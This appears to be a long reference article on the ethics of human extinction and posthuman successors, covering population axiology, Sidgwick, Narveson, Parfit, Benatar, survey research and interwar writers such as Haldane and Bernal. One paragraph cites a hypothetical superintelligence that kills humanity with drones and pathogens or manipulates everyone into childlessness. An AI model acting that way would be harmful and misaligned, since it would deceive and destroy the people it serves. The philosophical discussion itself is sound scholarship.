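# Humanity's long-term potential as a moral priority, and the case for and against posthuman successors

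## The claims at issue and the terms they use

Humanity's long-term potential is what humanity and its descendants could still achieve or become. Some philosophers, most prominently Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, consider protecting that potential one of the most important moral tasks. They weigh the risk of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic against a future that could last millions or billions of years. Most of them do not restrict this potential to the species *Homo sapiens*, which raises the questions of whether posthumans, beings whose capacities greatly exceed those of present humans, could realise it in humanity's place, and whether it would be good if they did.

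The literature on these questions is young. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, attributes this to two beliefs that made human extinction unthinkable in the West until the nineteenth century. One was the Great Chain of Being, a model of nature as a complete series of kinds, none of which could disappear because the completeness of the series reflected God's perfection. The other was the Christian expectation that the end of the world would bring believers eternal life. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Great Chain in the early 1800s, and Christianity lost ground among the educated classes soon afterwards, but philosophers did not begin to explore the range of possible positions systematically until around 2015. Much of the vocabulary below comes from Torres, who takes a side in the dispute as a critic of longtermism, the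 view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about the long-term future often run together three claims:

- The loss claim: most of what human extinction would destroy lies in the future, in lives and achievements that would never come about.
- The priority claim: preserving that future outranks other impartial aims, meaning aims that do not rest on the agent's own ties and loyalties.
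- The species claim: the value of the future does not depend on its belonging to *Homo sapiens*.

A person can accept the loss claim but doubt that anyone today can change the odds, in which case other impartial aims may come first. Or they may think that the size of a good does not settle what to do. In her 2017 survey *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves notes that many moral theories include side-constraints, which forbid certain ways of promoting the good, and prerogatives, which let people give extra weight to their own lives and projects. Someone with such a theory can agree that nearly all value lies in the future and still refuse to sacrifice present people for it.

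The priority claim can also stand without the loss claim. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that humans are the only known creatures able to take moral responsibility for what they do. Jonas derived a duty never to destroy the future possibility of such life. Anyone who puts that duty first doesn't need to estimate how much the future contains, and could even think that the deaths of eight billion people would be a larger loss than the loss of that future.

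Someone can accept the species claim while rejecting the other two. They might believe that a person who never exists loses nothing and that humanity has no duty to continue, but still agree that if conscious machines came to exist, their happiness would count for as much as anyone's.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects the species claim in *‘Humanity’*. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that a world of intelligent life without humans would be no better than one in which humanity had died out. Combined with the loss and priority claims, her definition makes replacement part of the catastrophe that one must prevent, whereas the species claim would make superior successors candidates for what is worth protecting.

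### Successors and how they could take over

Authors who extend "humanity" beyond our species differ on what it should include. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord's criterion is moral agency. In passages quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, he explains that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that "humanity" should include any new moral agents they give rise to. Torres reports that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, meaning that their interests count in their own right.

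These tests give different results for a superintelligent machine that feels nothing. It meets Bostrom's definition of humanity because it is intelligent and comes from Earth, but it may well fail the test of moral status. Meeting the definition of humanity does not make such a machine a good outcome, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of potential for desirable development.

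Four kinds of successor recur in the literature:

- An evolved descendant is a later species that natural selection produces from *Homo sapiens*.
- An enhanced human belongs to a line of people who alter themselves with technology, perhaps until they could no longer interbreed with present humans.
- An uploaded mind runs on a computer that emulates the processes of a particular human brain. A successful upload would keep the original's memories, values and consciousness.
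- An artificial mind has no human original at all.

If humanity died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth, that species would not be a successor in this sense, and Bostrom would not count its fate as part of humanity's future. Convergence Analysis draws the awkward conclusion that destroying humanity's potential might not be overwhelmingly bad if unrelated moral agents later made good use of the same part of the universe.

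Replacement could happen gradually, through evolution or self-modification, with no generation seeing a break. It could also happen voluntarily, if people chose to upload themselves or to have no children and leave the world to their successors, or it could happen by force. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", which is roughly voluntary, from a "killing-extinction", which is not. Torres shows how one cause could produce either. An artificial superintelligence might attack humanity with drones and synthetic pathogens, or it might persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and the species would die out over about 120 years.

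In the persuasion case, people have chosen the outcome if the machine convinces them with good arguments, but it is hard to say they have if it manipulates them. Humanity could also end through childlessness without everyone's agreement, because fertility only has to stay below the replacement rate for long enough. Even if every couple decided freely, the species could end against the wishes of many of its members.

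Writing in Salon (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears permanently with or without successors, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves none. If successors completely and permanently replaced humanity, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres also describes normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack an attribute or capacity considered essential. Replacement by unfeeling machines would be an example for anyone who considers feeling essential.

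Two people who both "oppose human extinction" can therefore disagree about replacement. One may want *Homo sapiens* to survive, while the other wants some worthy line of descendants to survive and may be glad for it to replace the species.

### Three families of view on extinction

The process of going extinct is also distinct from the state of being extinct. Torres compares this to the difference between dying and being dead, since someone may fear the pain of dying without dreading nonexistence. Nearly everybody agrees that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. They disagree about what, if anything, the state of being extinct adds.

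Equivalence views hold that extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct, so if nobody suffers or dies early, nothing bad has happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson held a utilitarian version, on which people would violate no obligation if they all freely decided to have no children. A contractualist version starts from T. M. Scanlon's theory, roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. If extinction had no involuntary bad effects on current people, they would have no grounds for rejecting a principle that allowed it.

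Someone can hold this position and still be greatly alarmed by the prospect of extinction. Torres, who holds it with qualifications, stresses that the violent death of more than eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe of its kind, and that knowing everything was ending could cause despair that ordinary disasters do not. Equivalence theorists can also disagree about whether a painless, instantaneous end would harm everybody or nobody, depending on whether they accept the Epicurean view that death does not harm the person who dies.

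On further-loss views, being extinct is a second source of badness. Depending on the view, the loss may be happy lives that never come about, unfinished projects such as a complete science, works of art, or the presence of any moral agents in the universe. All these views imply that extinction could be terrible even if it were painless and everyone had agreed to it. If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week, its badness would rise with the number of deaths. On an equivalence view, the badness would level off when the last person died, whereas on a further-loss view it would jump at that moment, by an amount that depends on how much the future would have held.

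Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Some cite philosophical pessimism, others the scale of actual suffering or the damage humans do to the rest of nature. Benatar's argument relies on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain. Existence contains pleasures, which are good, and pains, which are bad. Nonexistence contains neither, and he counts the absence of pain as good but the absence of pleasure as merely not bad. The argument has little force for anyone who treats the two absences alike. Not all pro-extinctionists think an empty world would be good. Simon Knutsson calls it the best possible world but declines to call it a good one. Almost all pro-extinctionists condemn killing as a means to extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front, which urged the release of engineered pathogens, is one of the few exceptions.

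Torres also applies the label "pro-extinctionist" to transhumanists and longtermists who expect posthumans to supplant *Homo sapiens*. If "human" means only *Homo sapiens*, the label is correct for those who welcome the species' end, but it hides a large difference between them and Benatar, who wants no successors. People who want posthuman successors usually regard final extinction as the worst thing that could happen, because of the future value that would be lost.

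### Value, probability and partiality

Most choices that affect humanity's survival change its probability rather than settle it. The usual way to account for this is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The standard definition of risk that Torres cites, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, has the same form. A very improbable event can therefore be a very large risk if its consequences are large enough.

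A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Finneron-Burns takes this definition from Johann Frick, who argues that humanity itself has final value. A better producer of happiness or knowledge could replace humanity without loss if humanity is valuable only as a means to those things. But if humanity has final value, replacing it may be a loss even if its successors do everything better.

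A reason is impartial if it holds for anyone, whatever their relation to the beings affected, and partial if it depends on such a relation, as a parent's reason to save their own child does. Drawing on Bernard Williams, Finneron-Burns suggests that it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos whether humans or robots make a discovery, but that it may matter to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind. A person could therefore accept that successors' lives are, impartially, just as valuable as human lives and still have a partial reason to resist replacement.

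### Comparing populations of different sizes

Extinction and replacement both change who will ever live, and how many. A population axiology ranks outcomes that differ in this way. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* expresses the simplest axiologies in terms of N, the number of people who ever live, and Q, their average lifetime welfare. A life is worth living if its welfare is above zero.

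- On the total view, the value of an outcome is N × Q. Adding a happy person improves the world by as much as that person's welfare. The main objection is the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives, some vast population of lives barely worth living is better.
- On the average view, the value is Q alone. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and implies a "Sadistic Conclusion" instead: adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding many lives that are good but below average, because the miserable few pull the average down less.
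- On a critical-level view, the value is N × (Q − α), where α is a fixed level, normally above zero. A life below α makes the world worse even if the person is glad to have it. These views also imply a version of the Sadistic Conclusion, and a higher α makes it worse.
- On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Narveson's slogan was that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

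Some theorists replace the critical level with a range, and hold that adding a life within that range makes the new population neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the old one. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* raises the objection that lives with nothing good or bad in them could then neutralise any amount of goodness or badness elsewhere. Greaves doubts that any view is free of serious drawbacks. Several theorems show that no axiology can satisfy every condition on certain short lists of attractive ones, so one must choose which intuition one is least reluctant to give up.

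An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that choice. In outcome H, 10 billion humans live in each century at a welfare of 50, for 1,000 centuries. In outcome S, successors replace them, and 40 billion live in each century at a welfare of 80, also for 1,000 centuries. In outcome N, nobody lives. The table excludes people alive today.

| | H: humans continue | S: successors replace them | N: nobody |
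|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | 0 |
| Total view | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Average welfare of these lives | 50 | 80 | none |
| Critical level of 60 | −10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 0 |
| Effects on people alive now only | depends on events | depends on the replacement | depends on how the end comes |

On the total view, S is best and N is worst. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of probability from N to H has an expected value of 5 × 10¹¹, which equals the total welfare of one human century. This is how the loss claim supports the priority claim. But the gain from H to S is more than five times the gain from N to H. Somebody who maximised expected total welfare would give up a guaranteed H for a gamble between S and N if the chance of S exceeded about 16 per cent. The formula does not take species into account, so 64 billion humans a century at a welfare of 50 would produce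 the same total as the successors.

With a critical level of 60, S is better than N, and N is better than H. The human lives are worth living, but each falls 10 below that level, so a longer human future makes the outcome worse. With a critical level of 40, H would again be better than N.

The average view ranks S above H, but where it ranks N depends on how well past lives went. Greaves specifies that the populations in these comparisons are timeless, meaning that they include everyone who ever lives. The average under N is therefore the average of past lives, and N ranks above H if that average is more than 50. Because the length of the future matters little in itself, Greaves and Ord describe humanity's continuation as a matter of relative indifference on this view, other things being equal.

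Tarsney and Thomas (2020) complicate that contrast in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Suppose that B people with an average welfare of m exist whatever anyone does. Adding N people at Q then changes the overall average by N × (Q − m) / (B + N). If B is far larger than N, the denominator hardly varies between options, and the average view ranks them almost exactly as a critical-level view with α set at m would. The number of future lives then matters a great deal. In the example, this effect would require a background population much larger than the number of past humans.

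The last row of the table follows the simplest person-affecting view, which counts only people alive now. Greaves calls this presentism and finds few if any serious defenders of it, since it ranks a future of bliss and a future of torment as equally good if no one in them is alive yet. Other versions give the same result here. Necessitarianism counts only people who exist whichever option comes about, and H, S and N have no future people in common. On harm-minimising views, people are harmed to the extent that their lives fall short of the best life open to them. Each future human or successor has a life in only one of the outcomes, so none has a better life open to them. On any of these versions, H, S and N are equally good unless what happens helps or harms someone alive now. S would rank far below a peaceful H if successors took over violently, but it could rank first if they arrived peacefully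 and cured present diseases.

Actualism, which counts whoever in fact comes to exist, gives a different result. If S comes about, the successors' welfare counts and S is better than H, but if H comes about, H is better than S. Greaves considers it a serious defect that the theory's ranking depends on which future comes about.

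## Extinction as the loss of future people, 1874 to 1984

### Sidgwick and Narveson

The idea that extinction is terrible because of the happiness it would prevent goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whose main work, *The Methods of Ethics*, first appeared in 1874. In the seventh edition (1907), he calls a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view". He makes the remark in passing, while asking whether an act can be right for a few people if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it. His example is celibacy, which he thinks acceptable because there is no danger that too few other people will have children.

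His verdict on the general practice follows from three premises that he sets out earlier in the book:

- The time at which a person lives does not affect the value of their happiness. Future people matter less only to the extent that our effects on them, and even their existence, are more uncertain.
- Utilitarians should maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. Sidgwick notes that economists of the school of Malthus often seemed to aim at the highest average instead.
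- Human life contains more pleasure than pain on average. His evidence is that the great majority of people act as if death were one of the worst evils, and that criminal justice relies on the same assumption.

If everybody stopped having children, total happiness (the number of people multiplied by their average happiness) would be zero for all later generations, when it could have been large. This would be a crime even if nobody suffered or died early.

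Sidgwick adds that the verdict depends on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He considers it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being, so his case for preserving humanity rests on its being an especially rich source of happiness. By the same reasoning, replacing humanity with a happier species would be an improvement. The argument also reverses if life is bad on average, because refusing to have children would then be a duty. Sidgwick knew this and referred readers to an 1890 book by a Professor Macmillan, who had worked out the consequences of pessimistic utilitarianism.

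Some people sympathetic to utilitarianism do not accept the premise about numbers. Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, counts it among the errors he believes Sidgwick introduced into the theory. Jan Narveson had already argued in 1967 that utilitarians did not need it. He thought the duty to promote happiness was a duty towards people, so someone fails in it only if they leave a person less happy than that person could have been. A couple who decide against having a happy child do not fail in this duty, because the child never exists, but if they have a miserable child, that child has a complaint. Narveson later summed up his position in a slogan as neutrality about making happy people.

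On Narveson's view, the universal refusal to have children is wrong only if it harms someone who exists, such as the last old people, who would have nobody to look after them. If they consented, or if machines could care for them, he would see nothing wrong with what Sidgwick called a crime. The two could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about this, because Sidgwick thinks an outcome can be worse just by containing less happiness, while Narveson thinks some person must have less of it.

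### The unborn in the nuclear debate

For most of the twentieth century, the loss of future people was a technical question about how to formulate utilitarianism. It became more practical in the early 1980s, when scientists began to argue that a nuclear war might kill everyone. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of all living people from the cancellation of all future generations, which he called a second death. He recognised that extinction does not seem to happen to anybody, but still considered the stakes infinite. He concluded that a small probability of extinction should weigh on us as heavily as a certainty, since a fraction of infinity is still infinite. That reasoning would implausibly make a one-in-a-billion risk exactly as urgent as a one-in-two risk.

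The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could leave much of the world dark and freezing for months, and 40 biologists who reviewed the findings could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Some people argued that the difference between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone was only a factor of ten. Sagan (1983) replied that any numerical comparison should include the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population of roughly five billion, lives of about 100 years and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. This comes to 100,000 generations and 500 trillion people. By this estimate, the stakes are a million times greater in a war that causes extinction than in one that kills 500 million people.

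On this estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is as bad in expectation as the certain death of 500 million people. But this assumes that a person who is never born is as great a loss as a person who is killed. Even someone who follows Sidgwick could object, since a violent death also causes terror and grief. Narveson would object to counting the unborn at all. Sagan did not argue the point. He also counted among the losses science, culture, the planet's evolutionary history, and the meaning that earlier generations' lives have from helping those who came later.

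Philosophers soon applied the same thought to deterrence. In Cold War arguments, people often asked whether Americans would be "better red than dead", meaning better off under Soviet domination than killed in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) considered this question too narrow because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

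### Parfit's two wars

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion, so civilised history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Of the two wars, only the one that kills everyone would be certain to prevent the rest of that history.

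Algebra shows what this depends on. Let L be the loss from killing everyone alive, and F the value of the future that would follow peace. Let r be the expected fraction of F that remains after the war that kills 99 per cent of people, allowing for the chance that the survivors fail to rebuild.

- Going from peace to the 99 per cent war costs 0.99L + (1 − r)F.
- Going from the 99 per cent war to the 100 per cent war costs 0.01L + rF.

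The difference between the two wars is therefore greater only if (2r − 1)F is greater than 0.98L. This requires several things to be true:

- The future would be good on balance, so that F is positive.
- It would be long or rich enough for F to be large compared with L, and its value does not shrink merely because it is distant.
- The failure of good lives or achievements to come about counts as a loss, even though nobody experiences it.
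- The survivors of the 99 per cent war would probably recover. If r is below one half, peace and the 99 per cent war are further apart than the two wars, however large F is.

The comparison depends on r, the chance that the survivors recover. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people, five billion people alive and certain recovery, the difference between the two wars is about 100,000 times greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. If r is only 0.4, the order reverses, because the 99 per cent war reduces the expected number of lives by about 300 trillion compared with peace, and killing the survivors reduces it by about 200 trillion more. Extinction is equally bad in both cases, but a near-extinction catastrophe could be almost as bad if recovery is unlikely.

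The premise about loss is more controversial. If F counts for nothing, the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is 99 times greater than the difference between the two wars. So people who give the answer Parfit expected may have done the arithmetic correctly but left out F, either because they reject the premise or because they did not think of it.

Parfit believed that two quite different groups would agree with him that extinction would be a great loss. Utilitarians like Sidgwick think what would be lost is a sum of happiness, while others think it is mainly what humanity might still achieve in the sciences, the arts and moral thinking. The second group doesn't have to hold that adding happy people is good, and Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick later defended further reasons that don't depend on this either. The utilitarian version needs a theory of when adding people makes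 the world better, and Parfit spent much of *Reasons and Persons* showing how hard it is to find one.

### Three problems about creating people

Parfit had written about the non-identity problem before the book, including in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. The essay begins with a technician who lazily fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, so he has clearly made things worse for them. But suppose a whole society chooses a risky energy policy. The policy changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and after enough time nobody is alive who would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims of a later leak have lives worth living, the policy was not worse for them, because without it they would never have existed.

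Most people think the risky policy is still open to moral criticism. In Part Four of the book, Parfit concludes that principles about harm to particular people cannot explain why, and that an impersonal principle is needed. His conclusion removes one argument that nothing is lost in extinction, which is that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. But it does not show that extinction is a loss. A principle that applies only when the same number of people will live either way can account for Parfit's example: it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. Someone can accept that principle without having a view on whether there should be any people at all.

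The Repugnant Conclusion is an objection to the total view, which gives the utilitarian argument its enormous numbers. Adding up everyone's welfare makes extinction so bad, but it also makes a vast, drab population better than a smaller, flourishing one. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 have a total of 800 billion, which is less than the total of one trillion for one trillion people with a welfare of 1.

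This is an objection to a way of measuring the loss, so extinction could still be a loss. On a critical-level view, for instance, extinction is a loss if future people would live well enough. But on that view, we can't judge the stakes from Sagan's 500 trillion future people without knowing how well they would live.

Other philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and keep the total view. Parfit hoped for a "Theory X" that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the other paradoxes. Some theorists now believe no such theory is possible, but Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, argue that Parfit's work provides all the parts needed to build one.

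The asymmetry is closer to everyday moral thinking. Many people believe that a child's expected misery is a strong reason not to have the child, but that expected happiness creates no reason, or at least no duty, to have one. The asymmetry damages the claim that extinction is a loss more than the other two problems do. Suppose that one in a million of Sagan's 500 trillion people, or 500 million people, would have lives of unrelieved misery. If happy lives add no value to the future and miserable ones reduce it, extinction is better than survival, even though everyone else would be glad to be alive.

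Few defenders of the asymmetry want that result. One way to avoid it is to let happy lives cancel out miserable ones, but not count any surplus of happy lives as making the world better. A future with enough happy people is then neither better nor worse than extinction.

### The sceptics' case and the replies

Narveson's neutrality remains attractive because it explains why nobody mourns the billions of possible people who were never conceived. But it has trouble with a simple comparison, an objection the philosopher John Broome made well known. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a welfare of 40, or the same child with a welfare of 60. If creating a person is neutral in the sense that it leaves the world exactly as good as before, both outcomes with a child are exactly as good as the outcome without one, and therefore as good as each other. This is false, because the child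 is better off at 60.

A defender of neutrality can answer that the outcomes with and without a child are incomparable rather than equally good. This removes the contradiction. It also means that extinction is neither better nor worse than survival as far as future people are concerned, and that nobody can say how much present sacrifice preventing it would justify.

Carlsmith (2021) offers another reply in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*. He reports that he lacks the intuition of neutrality, and that creating someone who will have a wonderful life seems to him to do something significant and worthwhile for that person. He adds that weighing this against other considerations is harder, so someone can agree with him and still deny that preventing extinction has priority over helping people who already exist.

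Uncertainty raises another problem for the asymmetry. Every child has some chance of a terrible life. If that chance counts against having the child, and the much larger chance of a good life does not count in favor, all procreation is wrong. To allow ordinary parenthood, a theory must let a child's good prospects offset the bad ones. Teruji Thomas addresses this problem in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* with principles that reduce choices about many people under uncertainty to simpler choices, about one person or without any uncertainty. Defenders of the asymmetry still have to settle some substantive questions, so he sets out several complete theories of it.

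If good prospects can offset bad ones for a possible child, it would be natural to let them do so for a possible generation too. The existence of some miserable people would then no longer be enough to make survival worse than extinction. But offsetting makes it permissible to create the next generation without making it a duty. The remaining reason to prevent extinction is the harm to people who exist anyway. With eight billion people alive, a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone saves 80 million lives in expectation. Someone completely neutral about future people could spend a career on preventing nuclear war for that reason alone.

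It is less clear how far this extends to later victims. A war in 2150 would kill people who don't exist yet, but a policy that prevented the war might also change who was alive at the time, in which case the people it benefited would not be those the war would have killed. In *Staking Our Future*, Andreas Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to question a related inference, that if an option is best for the far future, we ought to choose it. If he is right, Parfit could be correct about the difference between the two wars, but it wouldn't follow that preventing extinction overrides other duties.

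David Benatar goes further than neutrality. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he uses his asymmetry between pleasure and pain to argue that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues that missing pleasure is not bad for someone who never exists, because nobody is deprived of it, so existing has no advantage to offset the pain that every real life contains. In a summary quoted by the Christian advocacy group ARPA Canada, Peter Singer writes that, on this view, further reproduction will harm some children severely and benefit none. Singer then imagines everyone agreeing to sterilisation and partying their way into extinction, a choice that Sidgwick considered the greatest crime but that would be reasonable on Benatar's argument.

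Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defines antinatalism as the position that extinction is better than survival even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. She points out that, on this view, we would be obligated to choose extinction if what is better and what is right are as closely connected as many suppose.

Benatar supports his premise partly by appealing to common judgments. We are sorry for people who suffer in distant places, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. Critics answer that if the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it, then the absence of pain is not good either, because nobody enjoys the relief. One can also accept the judgments but explain them differently, for instance by saying that there is no duty to create happy people, although it is good when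 they exist. The premise also implies that a long and joyful life with one pinprick in it would be worse for the person than never having lived.

Benatar has a good reply to Sidgwick, who inferred from people's fear of death that life is good on average. A life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing, because people who exist have attachments and plans that death would interrupt. Their fear of death is therefore weak evidence about whether it is good to create more people.

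Views that give priority to reducing suffering can accept that happiness is good, but they differ on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness of the same intensity, and every life is either happy or miserable to the same degree, the future is bad overall once more than one life in eleven is miserable. If no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, a single case of it may be enough to make the future bad overall. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* fails to discuss whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones, although priorities depend heavily on the answer. This is a fair objection to anyone who argues that extinction is a loss because creating happy people is good, without considering the unhappy people.

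A difficulty for the strictest version is that, somewhere on a scale of slightly increasing pains, a great deal of happiness must be able to outweigh one pain while no amount can outweigh the next, which is barely worse. Allowing enough happiness to outweigh any pain avoids this, but then the conclusion depends on how much suffering the future will contain. Giving priority to suffering also does not automatically favour human extinction, since wild animals would go on suffering and nobody would be left who might help them. Many people with such views work on preventing the worst futures instead.

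Surveys give some support to both sides. In nine experiments reported in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022), the 5,776 participants generally considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts against the idea that neutrality is common sense. But they also gave somewhat more weight to suffering than to happiness overall. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* builds on the same research and concludes that the public's views, on average, favour preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings.

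### Do people find extinction uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about how most people would answer. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general, and about 78 per cent called it bad. They also asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, and the average answer was close to the midpoint of the scale.

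In the main experiments, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. The researchers used 80 per cent rather than Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the two catastrophes. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

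The researchers randomly assigned participants to this control version or to a variant. One variant replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A "salience" variant reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after a catastrophe that killed most people. A "utopia" variant described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

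| Found extinction uniquely bad | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | – | – |
| Salience | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

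As Parfit predicted, most people in the three lay samples, without prompting, found the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction greater than the difference between near-extinction and extinction. Schubert and colleagues suggest that participants concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They designed the zebra and sterility variants to weaken this focus, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the US sample the effect of sterility was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

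The utopia variant had the largest effect, which suggests that many people count the loss of a future if they believe it will be good. But the utopia group also read that humanity *would* recover and have a long future, whereas the salience group read only that it *could*. The utopia text also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some of the increase from 50 to 77 per cent in Britain may come from greater confidence in recovery, which Parfit's argument also depends on, or from concern for culture rather than for future happiness.

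The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different initial ranking, which in the control group was 17 per cent of the British participants and about a third of the Oxford students. Some of them may have been the most sceptical, for example because they thought it worse to leave a traumatised remnant alive than to end everything at once. Among all British participants, the figures are about 19 per cent in the control group and 67 per cent in the utopia group.

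Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers take this as a hint that more people would agree with Parfit if they thought about it carefully. This evidence is weak because the test measures resistance to tempting wrong answers in puzzles, and nobody knows whether the common answer about extinction is wrong. The answers from people focused on existential risk show that the task is connected with real commitments. But the researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably already met Parfit's argument.

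The US and Oxford samples were the team's own replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked different questions in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent in each sample said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, and between 6 and 10 per cent said it would be good. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Many people therefore have something like Parfit's concern when asked directly why extinction would be bad.

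When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in another sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. Coleman and colleagues then taught some participants to multiply probabilities by stakes and told them to apply the method to their answers. The training did not change how highly they ranked extinction against other issues.

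## Whether posthuman lives would be better, 1927 to 2010

### Remade humans between the wars

Sidgwick's case for preserving humanity implied that a happier species would be an improvement, but he did not ask how one might arise. Several British writers took up that question between the world wars. They were more interested in what humanity's successors could do than in whether those successors would be happier.

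In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) imagined the next 40 million years. People on Earth draw power from the tides for so long that the Moon eventually comes close enough to break apart, killing them. Before then, a few hundred thousand people resolve that humanity should outlive its individual members, and they breed descendants who can bear the heat and lack of oxygen on Venus. These descendants later record the end of the old race without much regret. It had been good at cultivating individual happiness, but they believe happiness does not add up from one person to the next, and they place more value on cooperation among millions. Sidgwick, who added up happiness across people, would have disagreed. The Spectator (1927) nevertheless described the settlement of Venus as Haldane's happy ending.

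The physicist J. D. Bernal argued in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) that breeding would change humans too slowly and only within the limits of flesh and blood. He wrote that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in food, although the brain is what counts. He imagined people spending their first 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to instruments and machines. It might live for another 300 or even 1,000 years. Electrical links between brains would later create compound minds, which could survive the deaths of their members because the group would keep each member's memories. Synthetic parts would gradually replace living cells until the human body survived only as a curiosity. Bernal wrote that the new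 life would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old".

Bernal favoured the change because he thought the body and brain must eventually limit what people can achieve, so that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end". This does not show that an unaltered human life is worse to live. He also did not think the successors would aim at happiness. He expected that most people of his own time would remain in a state of ecstasy if they could control their feelings, but that "the man of the future" would have discovered that happiness is not an end of life. He considered daring and experimentation the essential quality of life.

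Bernal did not expect everyone to take part. The scientists and those who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, might separate from the rest. From their point of view, he wrote, "the humanity that counts" would have changed, leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn" to do so. If there was not enough room for both, the transformed beings would reduce the others' numbers. If they settled in space, they could leave the Earth to the old humanity and manage it as a zoo, without its inhabitants noticing. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

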